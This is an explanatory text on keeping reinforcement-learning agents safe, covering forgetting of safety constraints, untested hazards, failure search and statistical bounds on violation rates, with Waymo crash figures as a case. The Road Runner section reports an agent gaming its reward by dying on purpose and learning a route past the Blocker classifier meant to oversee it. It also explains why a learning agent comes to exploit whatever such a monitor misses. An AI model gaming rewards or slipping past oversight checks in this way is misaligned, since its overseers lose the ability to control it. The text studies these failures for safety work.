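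The Blocker keeps its record of danger outside the agent, where the agent's learning cannot overwrite it. It also worked unchanged on other Pong agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But someone has to collect the examples, and the time this takes is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

Recording the dangers in Pong took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempted catastrophes). Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, there were about 100,000 observations for each attempted catastrophe. Starting with such an agent would have taken about 111 days, so it is much faster to record dangers before the agent becomes good at avoiding them.

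### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Pong stayed the same throughout training, but Coursey and colleagues tested what happens to safety when the task changes. In one simulation, a two-legged running robot must stay below 3.2 metres per second while it loses a leg, gets it back and later loses the other. A second simulation does the same with a four-legged robot. In the third, a robotic arm turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, then repeats the three tasks. The cost in this simulation is the mug's angle in degrees.

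Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to keep expected cost within the budget at every update. When the arm switched from the tap task to the button task, CPO's cost rose sharply, although the rule about the mug had not changed. The cost rose again when the arm returned to the button task.

A sharp rise in cost does not by itself prove forgetting. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports bursts of violations when an agent enters unfamiliar conditions, where it may have nothing to forget. The second rise is better evidence of forgetting, because CPO had already trained on the button task for two million steps. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO had forgotten the constraint.

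They also tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method against forgetting. After each task, EWC stores the parameters θ* and estimates how much each one mattered, written Fᵢ. While the agent learns the next task, EWC adds the penalty

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the quantity that training minimises. Here λ sets how strongly EWC holds on to old tasks. A parameter that strongly affected the old actions therefore becomes expensive to move. Safe EWC, their own variant, also subtracts five times the cost from the reward.

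| Method | Running robot: reward | Total cost | Forgetting | Coffee mug: success | Total cost | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 0.24 | 89% | 112,210 | 0.44 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 0.24 | 88% | 130,253 | 0.37 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 0.59 | 85% | 68,818 | 0.56 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 0.18 | 14% | 25,014 | 0.07 |

On the running robot, Safe EWC had the lowest cost in the study. With the mug, it kept the cost low but completed only 14% of the tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, and an arm that rarely completes its task has fewer chances to knock anything over. The mug costs varied widely between tasks and training runs, with a standard deviation of about 92,000 for CPO.

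The forgetting scores compare the reward (or the success rate, in the mug tasks) at the end of one visit to a task with that at the start of the next, so an agent can score well while ignoring the safety constraint. On the four-legged robot, PPO with EWC had a forgetting score of only 0.008 but a total cost of 11,062, compared with 886 for CPO. EWC helps preserve whatever the agent has learned, which here included running too fast. A safety score would compare the cost at the end of one visit with the cost at the start of the next.

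In an earlier study of the same running robot, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), Safe EWC at first broke the speed limit more often than CPO on the undamaged robot. By the fourth visit to that task, it broke the limit less often. This suggests that Safe EWC retained some caution between visits, although each visit also gave it more practice.

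### Measuring whether safety survives

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, measured how much safety agents lose when they are retrained. They trained agents on a map of Frozen Lake, a small grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice. They then retrained the agents on a map with different holes and tested them again on the first map. Every episode on the first map was safe before retraining. Afterward, 10% were safe with ordinary PPO retraining and 60% with EWC. The agents could tell the two maps apart because their input included a label for the map.

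Only a few decisions had to change for this to happen. After ordinary retraining, the agents still chose a safe action in 88% of the states where a wrong move could lead to a hole, but most of their routes passed through at least one of the remaining 12%. In a second game, where agents collect apples and avoid poisoned ones, the retrained agents had become unsafe in 7% of the critical states. They never reached those states, so all their episodes remained safe, and testing whole episodes would have missed the loss.

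SafeAdapt prevents such losses by limiting how far the parameters can change. It first lists every state in which some action is unsafe. It then computes a range around each original parameter so that any network within these ranges still prefers a safe action in every listed state. After each training update, it moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

A state with m safe actions passes the method's check only if their combined probability S exceeds m/(m + 1). This guarantees that the most probable action is safe. If an unsafe action were the most probable, each safe action would have a probability of at most 1 − S, so S would be at most m(1 − S), and therefore at most m/(m + 1). With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%.

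With these limits, all episodes on the first map stayed safe and the agents still learned the second map perfectly. On a larger 8-by-8 map, they did slightly worse at the new task than the unrestricted agents. The guarantee requires a finite list of states, correct labels for all unsafe actions and an agent that always takes its most probable action. It covers only the holes on the first map.

It is hard to predict how much an unrestricted agent will forget. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have not quantified how forgetting depends on the similarity between tasks. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that, in language models and simulated robots, how far fine-tuning had shifted a model's output probabilities predicted how much earlier performance it lost. But the Frozen Lake results show that a few changed decisions can make most episodes unsafe.

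### What "permanent" can mean

Avoidance is permanent in a frozen policy in the sense that the probability of each action in each state no longer changes. If the robot brakes at the corner with 99.9% probability today, it will brake with the same probability in the same state next year. Freezing also preserves any mistakes. In Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 0.3, so the frozen policy's safety would depend on when training stopped. Engineers therefore need to test the policy after they freeze it.

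An agent that keeps learning may forget and relearn to avoid a danger indefinitely while its average violation rate stays low. Suppose the warehouse robot forgets the blind corner 5,000 runs after each collision, and each run at speed then has a 2% chance of hitting someone. It will make about 50 such runs before the next collision, after which it learns to brake again. The robot therefore has about one collision every 5,050 runs, a rate of 0.02%, which is well below the owner's limit of 0.1%. But during those 50 runs, the violation probability is 20 times the limit.

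Replaying old collisions can make these lapses rarer, but it does not guarantee that they end. A guarantee requires a safeguard that further training cannot undo, such as SafeAdapt's limits on the parameters or a separate Blocker that remains in place. SafeAdapt covers only the unsafe actions on its list, and the Blocker has to recognise an unsafe action to stop it.

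## Hazards that past violations do not reveal

Even if the warehouse robot never forgets its collision at the blind corner, the only collisions in its training data are ones it has had. Whether it avoids a hazard it has not encountered depends on how the network generalizes the penalty to other states.

### From one corner to others

The shared parameters that cause forgetting also let a network generalise. For example, a very simple network could calculate the value of holding speed as 8.18 plus an adjustable weight for each feature present in the scene (a blocked view, a narrow aisle or a wet floor). All weights start at 0. The blind corner has a blocked view and a narrow aisle, so when repeated updates from the collision lower the value there to −2.64, the drop of 10.82 is split equally between those two weights, and each falls to −5.41.

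The robot will now brake at other blind corners, even in a wide aisle, where holding speed has a value of 2.77 and braking has a value of 7.94. It will also brake in narrow aisles with a clear view, perhaps needlessly. But it will hold its speed on a wet floor in an open hall, because it never drove on a wet floor in training and no update has changed the weight for that feature. Real networks form their own features from sensor data, so it is hard to predict which new dangers will resemble an old one closely enough for the robot to avoid them.

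Good behaviour in training is weak evidence that an agent will be safe in new environments. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, found that agents could perform perfectly in training and still fail dangerously in environments they had not seen. In a grid world, averaging several networks and adding a classifier that blocks dangerous actions made catastrophes much rarer. In CoinRun, a more demanding video game, similar methods made no significant difference. The uncertainty of the combined networks still helped predict whether a catastrophe was a few steps away, so an agent could use it to decide when to ask a person for help.

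*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a robot that halts when the uncertainty of its learned safety filter stays above a permitted level. The filter still prevented unsafe actions when toy blocks had colours that were absent from training. When the camera image differed much more from the training images, the filter became unreliable, its uncertainty stayed above the permitted level, and the robot halted. This protects the robot only if the uncertainty estimate rises when the filter is wrong.

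### A new way to die in Road Runner

In the video game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. They trained their Blocker, the classifier that takes over from the human supervisor, on 20,000 frames. An agent can raise its score in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second.

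The Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and for a long time deaths were rare apart from a few brief spikes. After about 16 million frames, the agent found another version. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The Blocker failed to stop this, presumably because the position was unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

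Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, or about one death in every 10,000 frames. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005. Since corrected labels helped so much, the unfamiliar position was probably not the only problem.

A classifier can do well on random examples and badly against an agent that is learning. Suppose there are 100 ways to die for extra points and the Blocker recognises 99 of them. An agent that picks among them at random gets past the Blocker in 1% of attempts. But an agent that is penalised for blocked attempts and earns points for successful ones learns to favour the one way that works. Eventually it uses only that way, and the Blocker misses every attempt even though it has not changed. The Blocker's accuracy early in training therefore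 does not predict its accuracy later.

An agent's own value estimates have the same problem. If ten routes all have a true value of 7, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 on average. The agent takes the route with that estimate. Experience can correct an overestimate, but if a rare hazard is the cause, the agent may have to commit a violation first.

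The Blocker showed no such gaps in Pong, where the danger depends only on the paddle's height. For more varied dangers, Saunders and colleagues suggest further periods of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* similarly trains its safety predictor on actions from both the cautious policy and the policy it will later be used to evaluate. This change and a smoother measure of danger together raised the rate of safely completed tasks on a real robot arm from 38% to 80%.

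### Kinds of violation seen only once

Engineers cannot list hazards they have never met, but they can estimate how often one will turn up. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on a similar problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If n is the number of episodes and s is the number of kinds of violation seen exactly once, then

chance that the next episode shows a new kind of violation ≈ s / n.

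This is because s of the n episodes contain a kind of violation seen in no other episode, so an episode picked at random from the n is one of them with probability s/n. The same reasoning applies to a new episode compared with n − 1 earlier ones. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives the version needed here, in which only "interesting" items count towards s, so episodes without violations add to n but not to s.

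Suppose the robot completes 10,000 test runs, of which 50 contain one violation each. Twelve of these violations are of kinds seen only once, and the other 38 are of kinds seen repeatedly. The estimated chance that the next run contains a new kind of violation is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. At 1,000 runs a day, the owner can expect about one new kind of violation a day at first, plus about four violations of familiar kinds.

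This calculation assumes that the policy is fixed, that the runs are independent draws from the same distribution as future runs, and that testers notice every violation. The result also depends on how testers sort violations into kinds. If they label all 50 "hit a person", no kind occurs only once and the estimate is 0. If they distinguish collisions by exact position and time, every violation is its own kind and the estimate rises to 0.5%, the observed violation rate.

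Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show in *Blind-Spot Mass* how strongly such choices matter for data from wearable motion sensors. They measured how much of the probability lies in states with fewer than a given number of examples. Dividing one dataset by activity gave 14 states, and adding sensor tilt and intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. It is therefore best to define the kinds before testing, for instance by the repair each would need.

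The estimate is also imprecise. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies this estimate to undiscovered software defects and calls it an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In a simulated program with 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 25 random reports averaged 29.3%, and the true chance of meeting an undiscovered defect averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the samples.

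*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n, or a typical error of 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 episodes. The worst case arises when much of the probability is still unseen. The error is smaller if new kinds are as rare as in the warehouse, but the count of 12 could easily have been from 5 to 19. A count of zero proves little, because a hazard that occurs once in 20,000 runs has a 61% chance of not appearing in 10,000.

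Repairs can also invalidate the estimate. A collision ends the run, so the run doesn't reveal any hazards further along the route. If engineers prevent all the known kinds of collision, the affected 0.38% of runs will continue into places they did not reach before, and some may end in new kinds of collision. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore limit their estimate to the current version of the software.

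### Looking for failures on purpose

Random testing spends most of its time on situations that the policy handles well, so it can need many episodes to find a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling. The median agent then fell about once in 110,000 random test episodes, so even a test as long as the whole training would have had a 7% chance of showing no falls.

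They instead used data from the agent's weaker earlier versions, which fell more often. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. The search then drew many random starting positions, tested only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. It took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall. In a driving simulator, the search needed 5 episodes to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

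Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting positions that had led to falls in training. This often found failures faster than random testing, but for one humanoid it found none, because the agent had learned to stand from all of those positions. It still fell from others.

The failure predictor relies on the assumption that weaker agents' failures are related to the final agent's. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a sense of how far this holds. They ran the final agent from 10,658 starting positions in a humanoid's training log. It passed from 439 positions where it had failed in training, and failed from 406 where it had passed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because they ran each position only once.

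DreamTest learns from the training log how episodes unfold and predicts whole episodes for new situations without running the simulator. In tests of parking, humanoid control and driving, its best versions found on average 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures among 50 chosen situations. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and driving, and at most four with the humanoid.

A search for hazards that past violations do not reveal should count only new failures. One search method starts from recorded failures and changes them slightly. In the driving task, it produced 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of these exactly repeated failures already in the log.

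Directed search can also be slower than random testing. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested agents that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the average number of tests each method needed to find a first failure in three simple control tasks.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
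| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 |
| MDPFuzz, guided mainly by low rewards | 2,341 | 616 | 96 |
| G-Model, which learns to generate tests | 658 | 836 | more than 96,000 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 |

In Cart Pole, all successful episodes earn the same reward, so rewards cannot guide a search towards failures. In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found them quickly. Prior Random Testing, Lin and colleagues' own method, spreads tests evenly but begins with the tasks that people expect to be hardest. Starting with those tasks works well for failures clustered among them, but the agents also had isolated failures elsewhere, which only the even spread could find.

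Most of these searches use simulators, which may not match the real system. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, note that a simulated failure may come from simplified physics, while a situation that looks safe in simulation may cause a real failure. They corrected the predictions of an easy-to-run simulator using a small number of tests that were harder to run, which in one task involved a real four-legged robot. Their method found up to twice as many failures as random selection and other search methods.

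Engineers can also train the agent further on the difficult situations. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) estimates one safe region under a strict limit on violations and another under a looser limit, then generates training states that lie in the second region but not the first. The generator learns from states the agent has already visited, so it may not produce a hazard unlike any of them.

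### What a found failure proves

A failure found by search proves that the policy can fail in that situation. If the situation can occur in deployment, the failure refutes the claim that no violation will ever happen, but it does not refute a certificate with ε = 0.1%, because the situation might arise only once in a million runs.

The share of failures in a search is also not a violation probability. DreamTest's 21.5 failures in 50 tests amount to 43%, but the same humanoid failed from only 6.6% of the positions that Xu and colleagues re-ran from its training log. The Good-Turing estimate needs random episodes for the same reason. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that when a program generates the test inputs, the estimate measures how often those inputs reveal a new defect, which may be very different from how often users encounter one.

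Testers can use importance weights to estimate the real violation rate if they know how much more often each situation occurs in their tests than in real use. Suppose someone is standing behind a blind corner in 1% of real runs, and testers arrange this in half of their 1,000 test runs. If they record ten collisions, all in these runs, each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated violation probability is then 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.02%, compared with the 1% of test runs that ended in a collision.

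With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate a humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with about 510,000 for random testing. But if the failure predictor wrongly rates a situation as safe, the search will rarely test it, and the estimated rate will often be too low.

A search that finds no failures does not rule out failures in situations it did not try. In Mountain Car, G-Model found no failures in 19 of 20 attempts, each with 100,000 tests, although 100,000 random tests of the same agent had found 56. G-Model had concentrated on a small part of the possible starting conditions, outside the part where the failures were. If the true failure rate is 0.056%, as the random tests suggest, the chance that 100,000 independent random tests find nothing is less than one in a trillion trillion.

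## Turning test episodes into a bound on the violation probability

Random test runs find failures slowly, but unlike the results of a directed search, their results can be used directly to bound the violation probability. The bound requires the same conditions as the Good-Turing estimate: a fixed policy, independent runs from the deployment distribution, and testers who notice every violation.

### No violations in n runs

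Let p be the warehouse robot's true violation probability. Each run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit ε is the value of p at which a clean test would have a probability of exactly δ:

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which gives ε = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If the true violation probability p is above ε, the chance that all n runs are clean is below δ. A tester who issues the certificate only after n clean runs therefore issues a false one with probability at most δ.

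For ε = 0.1% and δ = 0.05, n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 runs. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n. By this approximation, known as the rule of three, 300 clean runs support a limit of 1% and 30,000 support 0.01%. Raising the confidence to 99% at the 0.1% limit takes 4,603 clean runs, about 1.5 times as many, while lowering the limit to 0.01% at 95% confidence takes ten times as many.

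The 0.1% limit assumes that the bumper sensor detects every contact. If it misses one in five, the recorded rate is only 0.8p, and 2,995 runs with no recorded contact support a limit of 0.125% instead.

Requiring a test with no contacts can also reject a good policy. The cautious policy from the first section hits someone once in 2,000 runs on average, half the permitted rate, but has a 78% chance of at least one contact in 2,995 runs.

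### When the test records violations

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method in 1934. If n runs contain k violations, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of δ:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With k = 0, this is the equation for a clean test. The table gives the length of test that supports a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence.

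| Violations allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the cautious policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

A longer test that allows some violations gives a good policy a better chance of passing, while a policy whose violation probability is just above the limit still passes only 5% of the time.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, counted failures in this way for a simulated car that overtakes another while a third approaches. A simple controller drives forward without avoiding the other cars, and a learned safe policy takes over when a neural network predicts danger. To allow for the network's errors, they subtracted a margin based on its past mistakes, using conformal prediction. But they had measured those mistakes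 under a different rule for switching between the two controllers, so the margin did not guarantee that the finished system was safe. Of five networks trained separately, the one with the largest margin had the most violations, in 22% of 50 trials. They attribute this to the safe policy taking over so often that it reached situations it had not been trained on.

They therefore run the finished system from N fresh starting states, drawn from the deployment distribution, and count the k runs that fail. Their theorem gives the probability of a safe run a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. The proof takes a result that holds for a threshold fixed in advance and applies it to a threshold that depends on k, so the theorem as worded is too strong to be a classical guarantee. But the 95% limit from this distribution is still valid, because it equals the Clopper-Pearson limit, which doesn't rely on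 that step.

A filter combining all five networks had violations in 2 of 50 trials, compared with 23 of 50 for the simple controller alone. For 2 violations in 50 trials, the upper limit on the violation probability is 12.1%, about three times the observed rate of 4%. Even with no violations in 50 trials, the limit would be 5.8%.

### Choosing the best of many policies

Training usually leaves engineers with many saved versions of a policy. Suppose they test 100 versions, all with a violation probability just above 0.1%, for 2,995 runs each. About five versions will finish all their runs without a violation by luck, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If the engineers then choose one of these and certify at 95% confidence that its violation probability is at most 0.1%, the certificate is false.

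One remedy is to divide δ by the number of policies. With δ = 0.05/100 = 0.0005, each policy needs about 7,600 clean runs. The chance of at least one error among the 100 policies is then at most the sum of their individual chances, 5%, even if all the policies face the same test situations. The number of runs needed per policy grows slowly, and 1,000 policies would need about 9,900 clean runs each.

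Choosing a policy first and then testing only that one usually takes fewer runs than testing every policy that often. If the engineers compare 100 policies on 1,000 runs each and then test the winner on 2,995 fresh runs, they need about 103,000 runs instead of 760,000.

The same correction applies to Tabbara and colleagues' five networks. The best one had one violation in 50 trials, which would give a limit of 9.1% if they had tested only that network. Allowing for the choice among five raises the limit to about 12.6%.

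Lu and Yi avoid the correction for the number of policies by certifying a model of the environment. They sample what follows each action in each state and estimate a range of plausible probabilities for each state-action pair. They then use the worst case within these ranges to calculate an upper limit on any policy's violation probability. If all the ranges contain the true probabilities, the limits hold for every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. With 20 states and 4 actions, the method needs 80 ranges instead of separate tests of about a trillion policies. It also requires a finite list of states and the ability to sample every action in each of them, which is possible in a simulator but not in a warehouse full of people.

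### Stopping when the results look good

The figures in the table assume that testers fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose they plan 2,995 runs, see one violation and extend the test to 4,740 runs, where one violation is allowed. After a second violation they extend it to 6,290, and after a third to 7,750. Each of these tests would be valid alone, but together they give a bad policy four chances to pass. For a policy with a violation probability just above 0.1%, the total chance of passing is about 10.8%, more than twice δ.

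Discarding a failed test and starting again is worse. The same policy has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so it is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts.

A sequential test allows for such looks at the data. In one version, the robot starts with a score of 1. Each clean run multiplies the score by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008, and each violation divides it by 5. The testers issue the certificate if the score reaches 20. If p is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is

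0.999 × (0.9998/0.999) + 0.001 × (1/5) = 1,

and if p is higher, the average is below 1. A score that is never negative and does not rise on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. The testers can therefore look after every run and stop or continue as they like, provided they chose the multipliers beforehand.

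This freedom requires extra runs. A test with no violations takes about 3,740 runs instead of 2,995, and each violation adds about 2,010. A robot with a true violation probability of 0.02% would receive its certificate after about 6,260 runs on average. The division by 5 suits a policy with about that violation probability, but a smaller penalty for each violation would work better for the cautious policy, whose probability is 0.05%.

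### A small rate over many runs

Even with a limit on the violation rate, the number of people hurt can keep growing with the number of runs. At a violation probability of 0.1%, a million runs contain 1,000 violations on average. The warehouse completes a million runs in about 2.7 years, so the certificate allows an average of about one collision a day.

If the owner instead wants at most a 5% chance of any collision in a million runs, the violation probability has to be below about 1 in 19.5 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would require 58 million test runs without a collision, or 160 years of testing at the warehouse's pace. At that confidence level and with a 5% tolerance for any violation, the test must always be about 58 times as long as the deployment it covers.

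### The Bayesian alternative

The 95% in a certificate describes the testing procedure, not the probability that this robot is safe. A Bayesian analysis gives such a probability, but it needs a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believed about p before the test.

With a uniform prior, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m are also clean is

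∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

For n = m = 3,000, this is 3,001/6,001, or about 50%. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same result for software that runs continuously. After any period without failure, there is an even chance of another equally long one.

This is consistent with the certificate. Under the uniform prior, the 95% limit on p after n clean runs equals the classical limit after n + 1 clean runs. But even if p is 0.023%, well below the limit of 0.1%, there is about a 50% chance of at least one violation in the next 3,000 runs.

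Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a probability for the next failure, which is the event people care about. Choosing the prior is difficult. A uniform prior implies that an untested robot hits someone in half its runs on average, which is far too pessimistic. A common alternative treats each factor of ten as equally likely, so that p is as likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%. This prior needs a lowest value for p. Littlewood and Strigini note that without one, a test with no failures does not yield a valid probability distribution. The lowest value strongly affects the answer, as the table shows for a robot with 3,000 clean runs.

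| Prior belief about p | Next 3,000 runs all clean | Next million all clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 50% | 0.3% |
| Factors of ten equally likely, down to 1 in 100,000 | 78% | almost 0 |
| Factors of ten equally likely, down to 1 in a billion | 94% | 52% |
| Even chance that p is exactly 0, otherwise uniform | 99.98% | 99.97% |

Every row uses the same test data. The answer for the next million runs depends almost entirely on the prior, because 3,000 runs can hardly distinguish a violation probability of 1 in 100,000 from zero.

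A strong prior therefore needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure. In their example, someone who now gives it an even chance of lasting another million hours must have put that chance at about 46% beforehand. A developer's record provides limited evidence. If ten earlier products all met their targets and we start from a uniform prior, the next one has an 11/12 chance of meeting its target and about an 8% chance of missing it.

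### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules set a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such a strict target is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft.

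Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), did a similar calculation for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average would be 114 years.

One way to shorten the test would be to extrapolate from the improvement after each bug fix. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

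Another is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Testing cannot easily rule out rare shared failures. If they occur once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would most likely reveal none.

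Fast simulation helps more with systems that make decisions less often. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that handles one input a day.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument and say that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result can be trusted. For example, if there is a 1% chance that a simulator fails to register any collisions, no number of clean runs can by itself raise confidence above 99%. They also say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford, and that they had not set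 a fixed numerical limit, as is commonly believed.

### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this kind of test to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing at 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

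Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. This would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would show that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

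In September 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo reported that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver through the end of June. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. An outside study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81% fewer injury crashes.

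Waymo's more detailed figures run to March 2026 and cover 220.6 million miles. Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark, a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for three crashes over that distance is 0.035 per million miles, compared with the human benchmark of 0.23, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

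The evidence is weaker for individual cities. Waymo lists no such crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, with 51.8 million miles, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.06 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Austin, with 15.8 million miles, the limit is 0.19 and the benchmark is 0.17, so zero crashes is not quite enough to show an improvement. In Atlanta, with 5.4 million miles, the limit is 0.56, more than twice the benchmark of 0.23.

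These comparisons also depend on the figures for human drivers. Waymo adjusts those figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and it adjusts the injury crash figures for the estimated 32% of such crashes that nobody reports to the police. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see another limit, because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

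Waymo's 270 million miles do not yet show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, although the total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's published category combines deaths with serious injuries. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software and vehicles, so the total covers several policies, and a certificate for the current policy could count only the miles driven under that policy.

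## Why violation counts from training do not describe the final policy

A training log mixes policies far more than Waymo's mileage does, because the agent may change its policy after every episode. Suppose the warehouse robot's log covers 10,000 training runs, and 100 of them contain a collision, but none of the last 2,000 do. These counts do not justify assigning the final policy a violation probability of 1%, or treating the last 2,000 runs as a collision-free test of that policy.

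### What the whole log can bound

Let pᵢ be the violation probability of the policy that ran episode i. Each policy depends on what happened in earlier episodes, so the binomial formula does not apply, but a score like the one in the sequential test does. The score starts at 1. Each episode multiplies it by e^(pᵢ/5), and a violation multiplies it by a further 0.8. The average multiplier is e^(pᵢ/5) × (1 − 0.2pᵢ), which is never above 1, so the score has at most a 5% chance of ending at 20 or more. Nobody can calculate the score, because the pᵢ are unknown. But if it ends below 20 after 100 violations, then

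0.8¹⁰⁰ × e^(Σpᵢ/5) < 20, which gives Σpᵢ < 5 × (ln 20 + 100 × ln 1.25) ≈ 127.

With 95% confidence, the average violation probability of the 10,000 policies is therefore below 1.27%. This average is also the chance of a collision on each run if the warehouse draws one of these policies at random before each run. If it draws one policy and keeps it, that policy may be much worse than average, because an average of 1.27% allows up to 12.7% of the policies to have a violation probability of 10% or more.

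The bound is on the average over training, so it barely limits the last policy's collision rate. If the robot hit someone on every run under that policy, the average would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. The average can also greatly overstate the last policy's risk, for example if the robot learned to brake at blind corners around run 8,000.

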